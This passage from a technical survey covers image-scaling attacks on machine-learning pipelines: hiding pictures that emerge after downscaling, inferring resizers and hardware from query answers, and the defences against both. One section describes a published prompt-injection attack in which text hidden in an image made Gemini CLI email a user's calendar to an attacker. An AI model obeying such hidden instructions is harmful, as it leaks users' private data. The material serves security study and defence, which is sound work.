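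The attacker can sometimes reduce σ as well. Quiring and colleagues found that OpenCV's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods (Lanczos is a wider and smoother filter) all behave like nearest-neighbour interpolation when β is an odd whole number. In TensorFlow, this happens when β is any whole number. At these ratios the centre of the kernel falls exactly on an old pixel, and the kernels give zero weight to all the other pixels, which lie at whole-number distances from it. An attacker who knows the output size can choose the picture's dimensions to produce such a ratio.

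Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries, in releases from 2019, to see which were vulnerable. The table gives the kernel widths they found.

| Method | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 (tf.image) | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

When the width grows with β, the method uses every pixel, however large the picture is. Area scaling, which takes the plain average of each block, did this in all three libraries.

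Quiring and colleagues then attacked the first three methods in each library, using photographs and the classifier VGG19. The classifier recognised the hidden picture in almost every case, and the lowest success rate was 87 per cent, for Pillow's bilinear method. They also showed altered images to 36 people and asked what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, the participants missed most of the hidden pictures once β exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, they noticed the hidden picture every time. An attacker can force the desired label on these two methods only by making the large picture look like the target too, so a human reviewer sees much the same picture as the model receives.

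These results also corrected a 2017 suggestion by Xiao and colleagues that bicubic interpolation was a more robust choice. The attack worked against the bicubic methods of OpenCV and TensorFlow, so an operator can't tell from a method's name whether it is safe.

Default resizing settings have changed since 2019. Pillow 6.0 used nearest-neighbour interpolation if the programmer named no method, and version 7.0, released in January 2020, switched to bicubic. Later that year, *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) listed TensorFlow and OpenCV as vulnerable by default and scikit-image, another Python library, as protected. PyTorch's companion library torchvision used Pillow to resize ordinary image files. For pictures that a program had already converted into arrays of numbers, torchvision turned on anti-aliasing by default only in version 0.17, in January 2024. Two systems built on torchvision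 may therefore differ in their exposure because they use different versions, or because only one converts the picture before resizing it.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker needs to know the resizing method, how the library implements it, and the output size, but doesn't need the model, its training data or its scores.

The library matters because different libraries place the new pixels differently. In OpenCV 4.1, the centre of new pixel number *p* falls at position (*p* + 0.5)β − 0.5 in the old picture. In TensorFlow 1.14, it fell at *p*β by default. With β = 4, OpenCV's method reads pixels 1 and 2 of the first block in a row, while TensorFlow's reads only pixel 0. Both methods are called bilinear, but they have no pixel in common, so a hidden picture made for one library would disappear completely in the other.

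Lohn measured what happens when the attacker guesses wrong. He hid 1,000 small pictures in 1,000 large ones, each 2000 pixels square, targeting a system that uses TensorFlow's default bilinear method and an output size of 299. He gave the altered images to that system and to three others. The table shows the percentage of times the classifier's first answer matched each picture.

| Classifier and resizing | Hidden picture | Visible picture | Visible picture, unaltered images |
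|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, 299 pixels, plain bilinear (the intended target) | 86.6 | 0.2 | 86.9 |
| Inception V3, 299 pixels, anti-aliased | 0.3 | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| VGG16, 224 pixels, plain bilinear | 0.0 | 34.3 | 71.3 |
| VGG16, 224 pixels, anti-aliased | 0.1 | 67.7 | 69.0 |

With the right settings, the classifier recognised the hidden pictures about as well as it recognises ordinary ones. Getting either the anti-aliasing or the output size wrong reduced recognition to chance. The tests of different output sizes also used different classifiers, but this can hardly explain a fall to zero, since VGG16 recognises most ordinary pictures.

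An attack can still cause errors when the attacker guesses the wrong size. With VGG16, accuracy on the visible pictures fell by more than half because fragments of the hidden picture ended up in the shrunken one. An attacker who wants any wrong answer can therefore succeed with less knowledge than one who wants a particular label. Lohn did not try to minimise or maximise this drop in accuracy.

An attacker who is unsure of the model's input size can also prepare an image for several sizes. Lohn produced a picture that shows a sloth at full size, a shark when scaled to 299 pixels and a boat at 224. The two hidden pictures had to share a few pixels, so parts of the boat appear in the shark's belly. Each additional picture alters more of the original, so this works for a short list of likely sizes. The list is often short because many systems use a published model with a known input size, such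 as 224, 227 or 299.

Anything the pipeline does to the picture before shrinking it also makes the attack harder. Cropping changes β and puts the attacker's pixels in the wrong places, and blurring or sharpening mixes them with their neighbours. Xiao and colleagues noted in 2019 that an attacker who knows about such a step can often compensate by applying the reverse operation in advance. They also showed that an outsider can discover the resizing settings of commercial cloud services by trial and error.

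### Resizing that uses every pixel

The most direct remedy is to switch to area scaling or turn on anti-aliasing. Quiring and colleagues tested area scaling against two attacks adapted to it. One spread small changes over a whole block, and the other set as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both always produced the hidden picture's label, but they ruined the visible picture. The second attack typically had to change about half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28 per cent.

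The researchers measured the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two pictures match. They counted values above 25 decibels as a strong match and values below 15 as a failed attack. The adapted attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels. When the attacker could pick the source picture that best suited each target, the averages for the 100 best pairs rose to 16 and 12. The 16-decibel average is just above the cut-off for failure, so the researchers' verdict that the attack still failed depends on the pictures themselves, in which the target was always visible.

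They also tried to attack Pillow's scaling by hiding pictures with large changes to only two pixels per kernel and small changes to the rest. This never worked against Pillow's bilinear method. It worked once in 120 attempts against the bicubic method, but left obvious traces.

In Lohn's tests, anti-aliasing lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about two percentage points, probably because it blurs them slightly, and he notes that it can be far slower on large pictures. Part of the loss may also come from the kind of mismatch between training and deployment that *SysNoise* measured, which an operator avoids if they can retrain the model with the new resizer. Averaging also dilutes the altered pixels without removing them, which is probably why Inception recognised the visible picture in 82.1 per cent of altered images, compared with 85.0 per cent of clean ones.

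### Rebuilding the pixels that count

Some operators can't change the resizer, for instance because a model depends on it. For them, Quiring and colleagues proposed repairing the image before resizing it. The defender knows the resizing method, so they can compute exactly which pixels it will read. A filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of the pixels around it, in a window twice as wide as the scaling ratio, excluding any others that the resizer will read. If an attacker has altered only the pixels that the resizer reads, the filter removes all of those changes.

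After this repair, none of the altered images produced the hidden picture's label. The classifier gave the original picture's label in at least 99.6 per cent of cases, and on clean pictures the filter changed the answer about one per cent of the time. A variant that needs less computation picks a random pixel from the window instead of the median. It also stopped every attack, but the classifier gave the right answer in only 88 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the library and method, and about as often on clean pictures.

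An attacker who knows about the median filter can alter the surrounding pixels too. Quiring and colleagues found that this had little success until the attacker could change about 40 per cent of the pixels in each window, and that changing 20 per cent already left clear traces. They assumed in their tests that the attacker wants to insert an entirely different picture. The median is a strong defence then because the new value usually lies far from the old one, with many of the window's pixels in between. It is much weaker against an attacker who only needs to shift the value slightly.

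### Detecting altered images

Prevention doesn't alert an operator to an attack or clean a collection of training pictures for others to use. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses three tests to detect attacks. The first shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. If a picture of a sheep shrinks to a wolf, the enlarged version will look nothing like the sheep. The second applies a filter that keeps the darkest pixel in each neighbourhood, which tends to expose the hidden picture. The third looks for unusual bright points in the frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly patterns of each spacing occur in the picture.

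The researchers set the thresholds on one collection of images and tested them on another. A majority vote of the three tests classified 99.9 per cent of images correctly when the researchers used examples of the attack to set the thresholds, and 99.8 per cent when they used only clean images.

Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, repeated the tests individually on more varied data and got worse results. The frequency test did no better than guessing. Ordinary pictures, such as one of a car's radiator grille, can also have bright points in their spectrum. The darkest-pixel test reached 65 or 85 per cent, depending on how it compared the pictures. Shrinking and enlarging still reached 98.5 per cent with a simple pixel-by-pixel comparison. Comparing colour histograms, which Xiao and colleagues had proposed and Kim and colleagues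 had dismissed, did slightly better, at 98.9 per cent.

The 2023 study also improved on the frequency test. The resizer reads pixels at regular intervals, so an attacker has to alter them at regular intervals, which produces peaks at predictable places in the spectrum. If the shrunken picture has *m*′ rows and *n*′ columns, the peaks lie at multiples of *m*′ and *n*′ from the centre. A detector that checks only these places can ignore the radiator grille. The study's detector identified every altered image in the main test without a false alarm.

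Small alterations are harder to find. The researchers hid a black square of 225 pixels in the corner of the shrunken picture, less than half a per cent of its area. An attacker might use such a mark in training data to teach a model a secret trigger. The best frequency test classified 90 per cent of images correctly, and 79 per cent when the square had a rainbow pattern. The tests from earlier work all performed close to chance. Even the good detectors may be hard to use on a busy service. The researchers set their thresholds to allow one false alarm per hundred clean pictures, which would mean 10,000 false alarms a day on a site that receives a million pictures daily.

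An attacker who knows about the frequency test can defeat it by adding false peaks nearby. At a moderate setting, this cut the detector's accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, and 99 per cent of the altered images still produced the intended label. The images lost some brightness and contrast but remained clear. Quiring and colleagues recommend combining frequency tests with comparisons, such as checking an image against a copy that has been shrunk and enlarged again, which they expect to withstand an adaptive attacker. They offer no experiment to support this, but argue that enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture, so any hidden content has to reappear. The argument is convincing for a complete hidden picture. However, they concede that an attacker might spread a small mark over several patches, since the detector has to look for such marks patch by patch.

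### Attacking the resizer and the model together

These defences are all designed for an attacker who wants to hide a different picture inside the one submitted. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) describes an attacker who instead looks for an ordinary adversarial input, such as a slightly altered picture of a sheep that the model mistakes for something else, and uses the resizer only to make the alteration less visible.

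Gao and colleagues started from two existing hard-label attacks, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT. Both add random noise to an image and check whether the label changes to find which direction to move in. In a large picture, most random noise falls on pixels that the resizer skips or averages away. They instead draw the noise at the size of the shrunken picture, then work out which changes to the large picture would produce it. The attacker has to know the resizing method and output size to do this.

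In their main experiment, the researchers used OpenCV's bilinear method to shrink pictures from 672 to 224 pixels. They gave HopSkipJump 20,000 queries per picture and counted a success if the total change stayed below a fixed limit, adjusted for picture size. HopSkipJump succeeded on 53 per cent of pictures when it attacked the model without a resizer. The success rate rose to 60 per cent when it attacked the whole pipeline without using knowledge of the resizer, and to 90 per cent when it used that knowledge. The typical size of the change fell from 0.94 to 0.82 and then to 0.28.

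The last figure is roughly a third of the first, and the scaling ratio was 3. In their tests on faces, the change likewise became 3.1 times smaller at a ratio of 3 and 5.1 times smaller at a ratio of 5. The attacker apparently still has to alter the shrunken picture about as much, but the change is harder to see among the untouched pixels of a larger picture. Both ratios are odd whole numbers, at which OpenCV's bilinear method keeps only one pixel per block. The experiments therefore show close to the largest benefit an attacker can get at these ratios, and the benefit would probably be smaller at a ratio such as 3.5.

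Gao and colleagues then added the defences. With the median filter, the informed attack still succeeded on 67 per cent of pictures, compared with 53 per cent for the attack on the bare model. The informed attack needs only small shifts, so a pixel's new value lies close to the old median and few neighbours have to change. It did have to be adjusted for the filter, and without that adjustment it succeeded on 34 per cent. The three tests from *Decamouflage* failed because a slightly altered picture of a sheep still looks like a sheep after shrinking. The differences they measured were no larger than for clean pictures, and the spectrum showed no extra peaks. Quiring and colleagues left this attack out of their 2023 study because it depends on the model and needs many queries, so their improved frequency test has not been tried against it.

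Only the random filter withstood the attacks, even when the researchers gave the attacker full access to the model. Averaged over many random choices, picking any pixel from a window weights them all equally, as area scaling does. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators should use a resizer that weights pixels evenly instead of adding a filter to a vulnerable one. Randomness alone is a doubtful protection, because Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, examined random changes to the input as a general defence against adversarial inputs and found them flawed.

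Gao and colleagues also tried the combined attack on Tencent's commercial image analysis service, using 100 pictures with a limit of 3,000 queries each, at a cost of $1.18 per picture. It succeeded on 52 per cent of the pictures, compared with 22 per cent for the version that ignored the resizer. Even-weighted resizing would remove this advantage, but attacks that exploit only the model would still succeed on 22 per cent.

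## Working out the preprocessing from a system's answers

Operators rarely publish the resizing settings that an image-scaling attack depends on, but an attacker can often find them by elimination. The attacker lists the plausible preprocessors, sends the system a probe for which they would give different results, and rules out every candidate that doesn't fit the system's answer. They repeat this until only one candidate or group of equivalent candidates is left.

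### Elimination and its arithmetic

Suppose a system shrinks pictures fourfold in each direction, and the attacker suspects it uses one of four resizing rules. The attacker can tell the rules apart with two test patterns. One is a checkerboard of single pixels with a white pixel in the top left corner. The other has vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, that repeat in the order black, white, white, black. Every rule turns each pattern into a single even shade.

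| Resizing rule | Checkerboard becomes | Stripes become |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, left edges lined up | white | black |
| Nearest-neighbour, centres lined up | white | white |
| Plain bilinear, centres lined up | grey | white |
| Average of all pixels | grey | grey |

Neither pattern alone is enough to identify the rule, but the two together are, because no two rules give the same pair of shades. The same reasoning applies with hard-label access, but the attacker can't see the shades and has to find pictures whose shrunken versions get different labels.

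A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list. Three answers have 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible combinations, which is too few for twelve candidates. Four answers have 16, so the attacker needs at least four. If each answer can take four values, two might be enough. The attacker can reach these minimums only with probes that split the list evenly, and such probes may not exist. If each probe tests one candidate, the attacker needs up to 11 answers, and between six and seven on average.

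Answers can also be wrong. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, all four are right only 66 per cent of the time. The attacker can ask each question five times and go with the majority, which is wrong only if at least three of the five answers are. The probability of that is

10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 per cent. The chance of at least one error in the four decisions falls from 34 to about 3 per cent, and the number of queries rises from 4 to 20.

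This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Many systems always give the same answer to the same picture, so sending one probe five times would only repeat the same mistake. The attacker needs five different pictures that test the same question.

Repeating the test doesn't help if the system's actual preprocessing routine is missing from the attacker's list of candidates. An attacker who rules out every candidate can at least tell that the list is incomplete. If one candidate remains, they can check it on new pictures for which it predicts an unusual answer.

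Preprocessing is also harder to identify when it has several steps. Twelve resizers, ten crop sizes and six compression levels make 720 combinations, though only 28 candidates to test if the attacker can examine each step separately. But one step can hide the effect of another. A service that compresses uploads before shrinking them may blur a fine checkerboard so much that every resizer returns the same grey. If a step is random, such as a crop at a random position, no single prediction fits all the system's answers.

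### Hidden animals as probes

In 2019, Xiao and colleagues used image-scaling attacks to find the resizing settings of four commercial image recognition services. They noticed that most common image classifiers took square images between 201 and 300 pixels across, and that popular frameworks usually used nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic resizing by default. With 100 sizes, three methods and two libraries, OpenCV and Pillow, they had 600 candidate settings.

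For each preprocessing setting, the researchers could make a picture whose hidden content appears only when the service shrinks it with that setting. If the service's answer matches the hidden content, it probably uses that setting. To reduce the number of queries, they divided a white picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels into four regions and hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in them, each for a different setting. An answer of "rat" suggested that the service used the rat's setting. All 600 settings fitted into 150 pictures, and the search took a few minutes at most. Using more regions would have reduced the number of pictures, but the classifier might not have recognised the smaller animals.

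| Service | Inferred size | Inferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV bicubic |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV bilinear |

The evidence for the inferred settings is that attacks built on them worked. The researchers didn't have the companies' actual settings for comparison. They collected 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, and hid the same image of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their most confident answer every time. Azure returned several descriptive tags per picture, and for more than 60 per cent of the pictures it gave the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

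This is good evidence, since Lohn found that a wrong output size or filter reduced recognition of hidden pictures to chance. But it only identifies settings that behave like the real ones on these pictures. For example, Baidu's service may have resized pictures to 256 pixels and then cropped them to 224, a common combination. The sheep was in the centre, so the crop would not have removed it. Azure's weaker result could mean that the inferred settings were slightly wrong, or that its tags work differently from a ranked list of labels.

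Xiao and colleagues reported the problem to all four companies. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers. The settings in the table may therefore have changed long ago.

The method works best on resizers that ignore most pixels. The attacker could alter a probe more heavily, since it doesn't have to fool a human, but an animal that remains visible after a resizer averages the pixels would also show up under many wrong settings. If the search finds no match, the attacker can't tell whether the service uses a safe resizer or one missing from the list.

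### Pairs of pictures on the border between two labels

Sitawarin and colleagues developed a method that also works for cropping and compression and requires only hard-label access and ordinary image files. Earlier methods for copying whole models needed much more precise inputs and outputs, as well as between a thousand and ten million queries even for a very small network.

The attacker starts with two pictures that get different labels, such as a cat and a dog, and makes them more alike. They mix the pictures by taking each pixel at random from one or the other, then send the mixture to the service. If it gets the label "cat", it replaces the cat picture, and otherwise it replaces the dog picture. Each round removes about half of the differences, until the pictures differ in only one colour value of one pixel. The attacker then repeatedly halves that difference until it is a single step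 out of 255. The two pictures are now boundary samples, which look identical but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries, depending on the size of the pictures.

Next, the attacker guesses a preprocessor and changes both pictures in ways that this preprocessor would erase. For example, if the guess is a crop to the central 224 pixels, the attacker can paint over everything outside that area. If the guess is right, the model receives the same two pictures as before, so both labels stay the same. If the service keeps more of the picture than the attacker guessed, some of the paint reaches the model and will probably push one of the pictures across the border. The attacker uses a pair because the change might push a single picture further from the border, which would leave its label unchanged.

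For other preprocessors, the attacker can find harmless changes by trial and error on their own computer, without querying the target. They raise or lower one randomly chosen pixel value by one step, run the suspected preprocessor, and keep the change if the output is identical. After enough rounds, the picture differs a great deal from the original, but the suspected preprocessor still produces the same output.

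Sitawarin and colleagues' conference poster also describes a simpler version, in which the attacker applies the suspected preprocessor before sending the picture. An attacker who suspects JPEG compression at quality 60 would compress the picture at that quality first. If the service does the same, the second compression should change nothing. This works only for preprocessors that have no further effect when applied a second time. Cropping and resizing to a fixed size have this property, but compression by neural networks doesn't.

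In both versions, a correct guess should pass every test, so the attacker can reject a guess after one changed label, without a majority vote. A wrong guess can still pass by luck, so the researchers accepted a guess only when the probability of this was at most 1 per cent. If a wrong guess has an even chance of passing each test, seven tests reduce that probability to 0.8 per cent.

They tried the method on public image classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, choosing ten at random for each experiment. Most models on the site come with a description of their preprocessing, so the researchers could check the results.

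| Preprocessor to identify | Queries needed (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Central crop of any size | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resize to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |
| Resize with a commonly used setting | 48.7 ± 6.8 |

The crop size takes few queries to find because each answer can rule out many sizes. If the labels stay the same, the true crop is no larger than the guess, and if a label changes, it is larger, so the attacker can halve the range with each guess. After the 40 or so queries for the pair of pictures, the search itself takes only about a dozen more.

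An attacker who guesses the wrong resizing setting learns nothing about the neighbouring sizes, so they have to try one after another. The number of queries therefore depends on how far down the list the right setting is, which explains the large spread. Seven sizes between 224 and 512 pixels, each with bilinear or bicubic interpolation, counted as common because at least two models used them. Limiting the search to these 14 candidates reduced the average from 632 queries to about 49. An attacker could try the common settings first and move on to the full list only if none fits.

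Sitawarin and colleagues propose identifying several preprocessors one at a time. The attacker identifies the first step while treating everything after it as part of the model, then uses the result to build test pictures for the next step. The order of resizing and cropping hardly matters. Shrinking a picture from 1024 to 256 pixels and then cropping it to 224 has almost the same effect as cropping it to 896 and then shrinking it to 224. If the system uses the first order and the attacker infers the second, the attacker can use that description just as well.

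The researchers call this extension trivial, but their query counts are for single steps. They also don't report how often the method identified the wrong preprocessor. With ten models per experiment, they could only have estimated such a rate roughly. The models' settings are also public, while a company's private pipeline may contain steps that no list of common settings includes.

Boundary samples could also be unreliable on graphics cards, whose results sometimes changed after a restart in tests by Schlögl and colleagues. If such a change altered a label during the search, an attacker might reject the correct preprocessor. They could guard against this by occasionally resending the original pair to check that its labels haven't changed.

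An attacker has to work out a pipeline's preprocessing only once and can then reuse the result for every later adversarial input. According to Sitawarin and colleagues, a few hundred queries are often enough, and identifying one preprocessor usually takes fewer queries than constructing one adversarial input.

### Test patterns for AI assistants

Many AI assistants accept pictures of different sizes, but the software around the model may still shrink large uploads. Trail of Bits exploited this resizing in the prompt injection attacks it published in August 2025. In prompt injection, a model mistakes instructions in material such as a picture or a web page for legitimate ones.

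Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* explains that the researchers had to identify each product's resizing method and implementation before they could attack it. They sent test pictures with checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns (the wavy bands that appear when two fine patterns overlap). Each resizer leaves characteristic flaws, or artefacts, in such pictures.

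Nearest-neighbour interpolation turns a slanted edge between black and white into a staircase. A resizer that averages pixels turns it into a smooth strip of grey, and a wider filter makes the strip wider. Concentric circles cover all directions, and circles that get finer towards the outside also cover a range of spacings. False rings appear where the circles are too fine for the resizer, and their position depends on how much the picture has shrunk. Bands along the picture's border show how a library handles the missing pixels beyond it.

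Bicubic interpolation often leaves faint dark or light lines beside a sharp edge, an artefact called ringing, because it gives some of the outer pixels a small negative weight. Suppose it computes a new pixel halfway along a row with the values 100, 100, 100 and 200. Programmers commonly set a constant in the bicubic formula to either −0.5 or −0.75. The new pixel is 94 with −0.5 and 91 with −0.75, darker than any of the four old ones. Nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation can't produce this effect. Ringing is therefore evidence of bicubic interpolation or a similar filter, and its strength can help to identify the implementation.

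Trail of Bits reports that these patterns were typically enough to determine both the method and the implementation. It doesn't give error rates, the number of test pictures used per product, or the settings it found. As with Xiao and colleagues, the main evidence is that the later attacks worked. That evidence is somewhat weaker here, because the researchers had prepared several attacks and could have found the right one by trying each. They list better fingerprinting methods as future work.

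### Instructions that appear only after shrinking

The most serious demonstration involved Gemini CLI, a command-line program for using Google's Gemini models. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and when the program shrank it, text appeared in areas that had been dark. The text was an instruction to email the user's calendar entries to the attacker, and the assistant did so through Zapier, a connected automation service.

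The attack was possible partly because the program showed no preview of the shrunken picture, so the user never saw the instructions. The program was also set to let the assistant use the connected service without asking for confirmation. Either a preview or a confirmation request would have given the user a chance to stop the attack.

Trail of Bits also got hidden instructions past users of these products:

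- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's website
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

Vertex AI Studio was particularly misleading because it showed the full-size picture while the model received the small version. The researchers believe many other products are vulnerable, and they released a program called Anamorpher that creates such pictures for testing.

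Trail of Bits lists the case as a 2025 disclosure concerning Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. Neither its article nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. The researchers later presented the work at Black Hat Europe. The abstract, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the warning to other preprocessing, including dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots, and changes to audio.

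### Attacks that do without fingerprinting

An attacker might be able to skip the fingerprinting and adjust a picture until the attack works. Zeeshan and Satti (2025) tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Chameleon*. Their program changed a picture slightly, checked the model's response, and kept changes that brought the response closer to the attacker's goal. They report success in 87 or 91 per cent of 100 trials, depending on the search method.

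These figures are weak evidence. The experiment used only 20 pictures and one model, and the abstract gives a different success rate, 84.5 per cent. The researchers also report nearly the same success with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which would be surprising if a hidden message had to survive a particular resizer. They appear to have counted unintended classifications as successes, so in some trials the changes may have disrupted the model's classification without conveying any instruction.

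A more careful study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), used text that doesn't depend on the exact resizer. It used an image generator to work words into the broad light and dark areas of busy scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth. At full size, the fine texture distracts from the letters, but shrinking the picture removes the texture and leaves the letters. Averaging the pixels also removes the texture, so a resizer that uses every pixel gives little protection against this kind of picture.

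The researchers made 300 pictures, each 512 pixels square, and showed them to four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted an attack as successful if the model couldn't read the text at full size but could after they shrank the picture. They made no claim about whether people could see the text.

| Width after shrinking (pixels) | Average success (per cent) |
|---|---|
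| 64 | 58.75 |
| 128 | 17.68 |
| 224 | 6.85 |
| 336 | 5.60 |

The attack works well only when the system shrinks pictures drastically. At 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, it succeeded about one time in fifteen. The researchers also placed the pictures on web pages visited by AI agents, which can click and type for a user. The agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than with other pictures, but did what the attacker wanted in only about 4 per cent of cases. Attackers can therefore sometimes succeed without fingerprinting, but on this evidence they lose most of their success at realistic sizes.

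### The recommended remedies

Trail of Bits recommends that operators limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. This removes the weakness but, as Xiao and colleagues noted, rarely suits public websites. If an operator must shrink or otherwise change a picture, Trail of Bits advises showing the user exactly what the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. This preview helps only if somebody looks at it, and nobody does when an automatic filter checks thousands of uploads.

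The company advises against relying on a search for the least vulnerable resizing method. Quiring and colleagues did find that averaging every pixel stopped attackers from hiding a complete picture, but their tests covered pictures hidden in the few pixels that a resizer reads. The letters made by Zhao and colleagues are in the broad shading, so they should survive averaging. An operator still benefits from a resizer that uses every pixel, because it blocks the more effective attack.

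Zhao and colleagues tested a detector that compares what a model reads in the same picture at several sizes. It reduced their attack's success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent. When they gave the attacker one round to adapt to the detector, it reduced the success rate from 42.5 to 15.0 per cent. This was a mild test, since a determined attacker could keep adapting. The detector rejected none of the ordinary pictures in the comparison group.

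Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be limiting what an assistant may do. Text in a picture should never trigger a sensitive action, such as sending private data, unless the user explicitly confirms it. The conference abstract also mentions the action selector pattern, which lets the model choose only from a fixed list of permitted actions. These measures would work even if the attacker had identified the resizer perfectly, and they also protect against instructions hidden in emails or web pages. They don't help a content filter or a classifier, where the wrong label is the harm, so those systems still need safe resizing.

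## Identifying numerical libraries and hardware from scores and labels

Backends and processors are harder to identify than resizers, because they usually affect only the last digits of a score. An attacker who receives all the digits can compare them with scores from reference systems. If the system returns only a label, the attacker needs boundary samples, which are inputs so close to the decision boundary that a difference in those digits changes the label.

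Rounded scores reveal little more than labels do. For example, 0.98742348 and 0.98742346 both become 0.987 when rounded to three decimal places. A difference this small changes the rounded score only if a rounding threshold lies between the two numbers, which happens for about one picture in 50,000.

### Nine machines and the digits they return

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines*, asked whether an investigator could trace a model's output to the kind of machine that produced it. They ran three image classifiers on nine machines, three of their own and six rented from Google and Amazon. All nine used ordinary processors and TensorFlow 2.3.0. They gave each classifier one test picture and grouped the machines whose scores matched in every bit.

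Scores from the simplest classifier, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, separated the machines into four groups. Scores from each of the other two classifiers, which have 20 and 32 layers, separated them into the same six groups. The groups largely followed processor generations. For example, a Skylake machine from Google and one from Amazon produced identical scores.

Amazon didn't state the processor generation of one machine. That machine's scores matched those of Google's Broadwell machine, so it probably contained a Broadwell processor too. Another Amazon machine was listed as a Broadwell, but its scores on the two larger models matched no other machine's. The cloud providers guaranteed only a minimum generation, so this machine may have contained a newer processor.

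Some models gave identical scores on all nine machines. The digit reader did so once the researchers removed its convolutional layers, and so did a test model with one convolutional layer. A test model with two small convolutional layers was enough to distinguish the Skylake machines from the others.

The fingerprint can also identify the wrong machine. TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices, prepares a model in a separate step that fixes how the calculation will run. A model prepared on one of the researchers' own machines gave the same scores on all three. When they prepared the larger models separately on each machine, the three versions of each model gave different scores even when run on the same machine. An attacker studying such a system may therefore mistake the computer on which a developer prepared the model for the one that answers requests.

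### Boundary samples

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, give an example of a boundary sample that started as an ordinary picture of a shirt, which the model recognised with a confidence of 95.59 per cent. After tiny changes to the pixels, different processors gave these answers:

| Processor | Label | Confidence (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Rome | shirt | 50.00011 |
| Intel Haswell and Broadwell | shirt | 50.00008 |
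| Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake | shirt | 50.00004 |
| Intel Sandy Bridge and Ivy Bridge | coat | 49.99996 |

An attacker who sees the confidence can tell all four groups apart with this one picture. The label alone shows only whether the processor is a Sandy Bridge or Ivy Bridge.

The researchers need full access to the model to make a boundary sample. They calculate how each pixel value affects the result and move the picture step by step towards the border between two classes. The steps get smaller as the gap between the two leading scores shrinks. If the picture crosses the border, the next step goes back.

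In the forensics paper, this search used only one machine and stopped when the gap fell below 10<sup>−8</sup> or after 300 steps. For one picture, the two leading scores on an Intel machine ended up 2 ULP apart. The Intel machine labelled it a cat and an AMD machine labelled it a dog. Most pictures this close to the border still got the same label on every machine, because they didn't fall in the narrow space between one machine's border and another's. The researchers made 100 boundary samples for each classifier. The label differed between machines for 48 of the handwritten digits, 12 of the pictures of clothing, and 3 of the pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

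*iNNformant* adds a second phase that queries all the candidate processors. The first phase still approaches the border on a local computer, where each step uses few resources. The second then adjusts the picture until one group of processors gives a different label from all the others. The candidates were the four groups in the table, which the researchers rented from Google. The search started from 400 pictures per collection and succeeded for 70.5 per cent of the clothing pictures and 28.25 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

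These percentages measure how often the search produced a usable probe, not how accurately the attacker can identify a target. A failed search uses only computing time on the reference systems. The attacker can't choose which group a probe will single out, but can keep trying with new pictures. For clothing, probes that single out Skylake and Cascade Lake were the rarest, and an attacker would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one after about 40 starting pictures. For the rarest group with CIFAR-10, reaching the same chance would take about 85. With probes for three of the four groups, the attacker can tell which group the target belongs to in at most three queries, as long as the target matches one of the reference systems.

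The changes to the pictures may be too small to be useful in practice. Schlögl and colleagues could assemble a complete set of probes with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 70 decibels, which means that a typical pixel changes by less than a tenth of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so saving such a probe as a PNG would mostly restore the original picture. The probes therefore suit a service that accepts raw floating-point numbers. The researchers left probes that survive 8-bit rounding for later work. They also tried ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, but found no boundary samples in a reasonable time.

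### Pushing two platforms towards different labels

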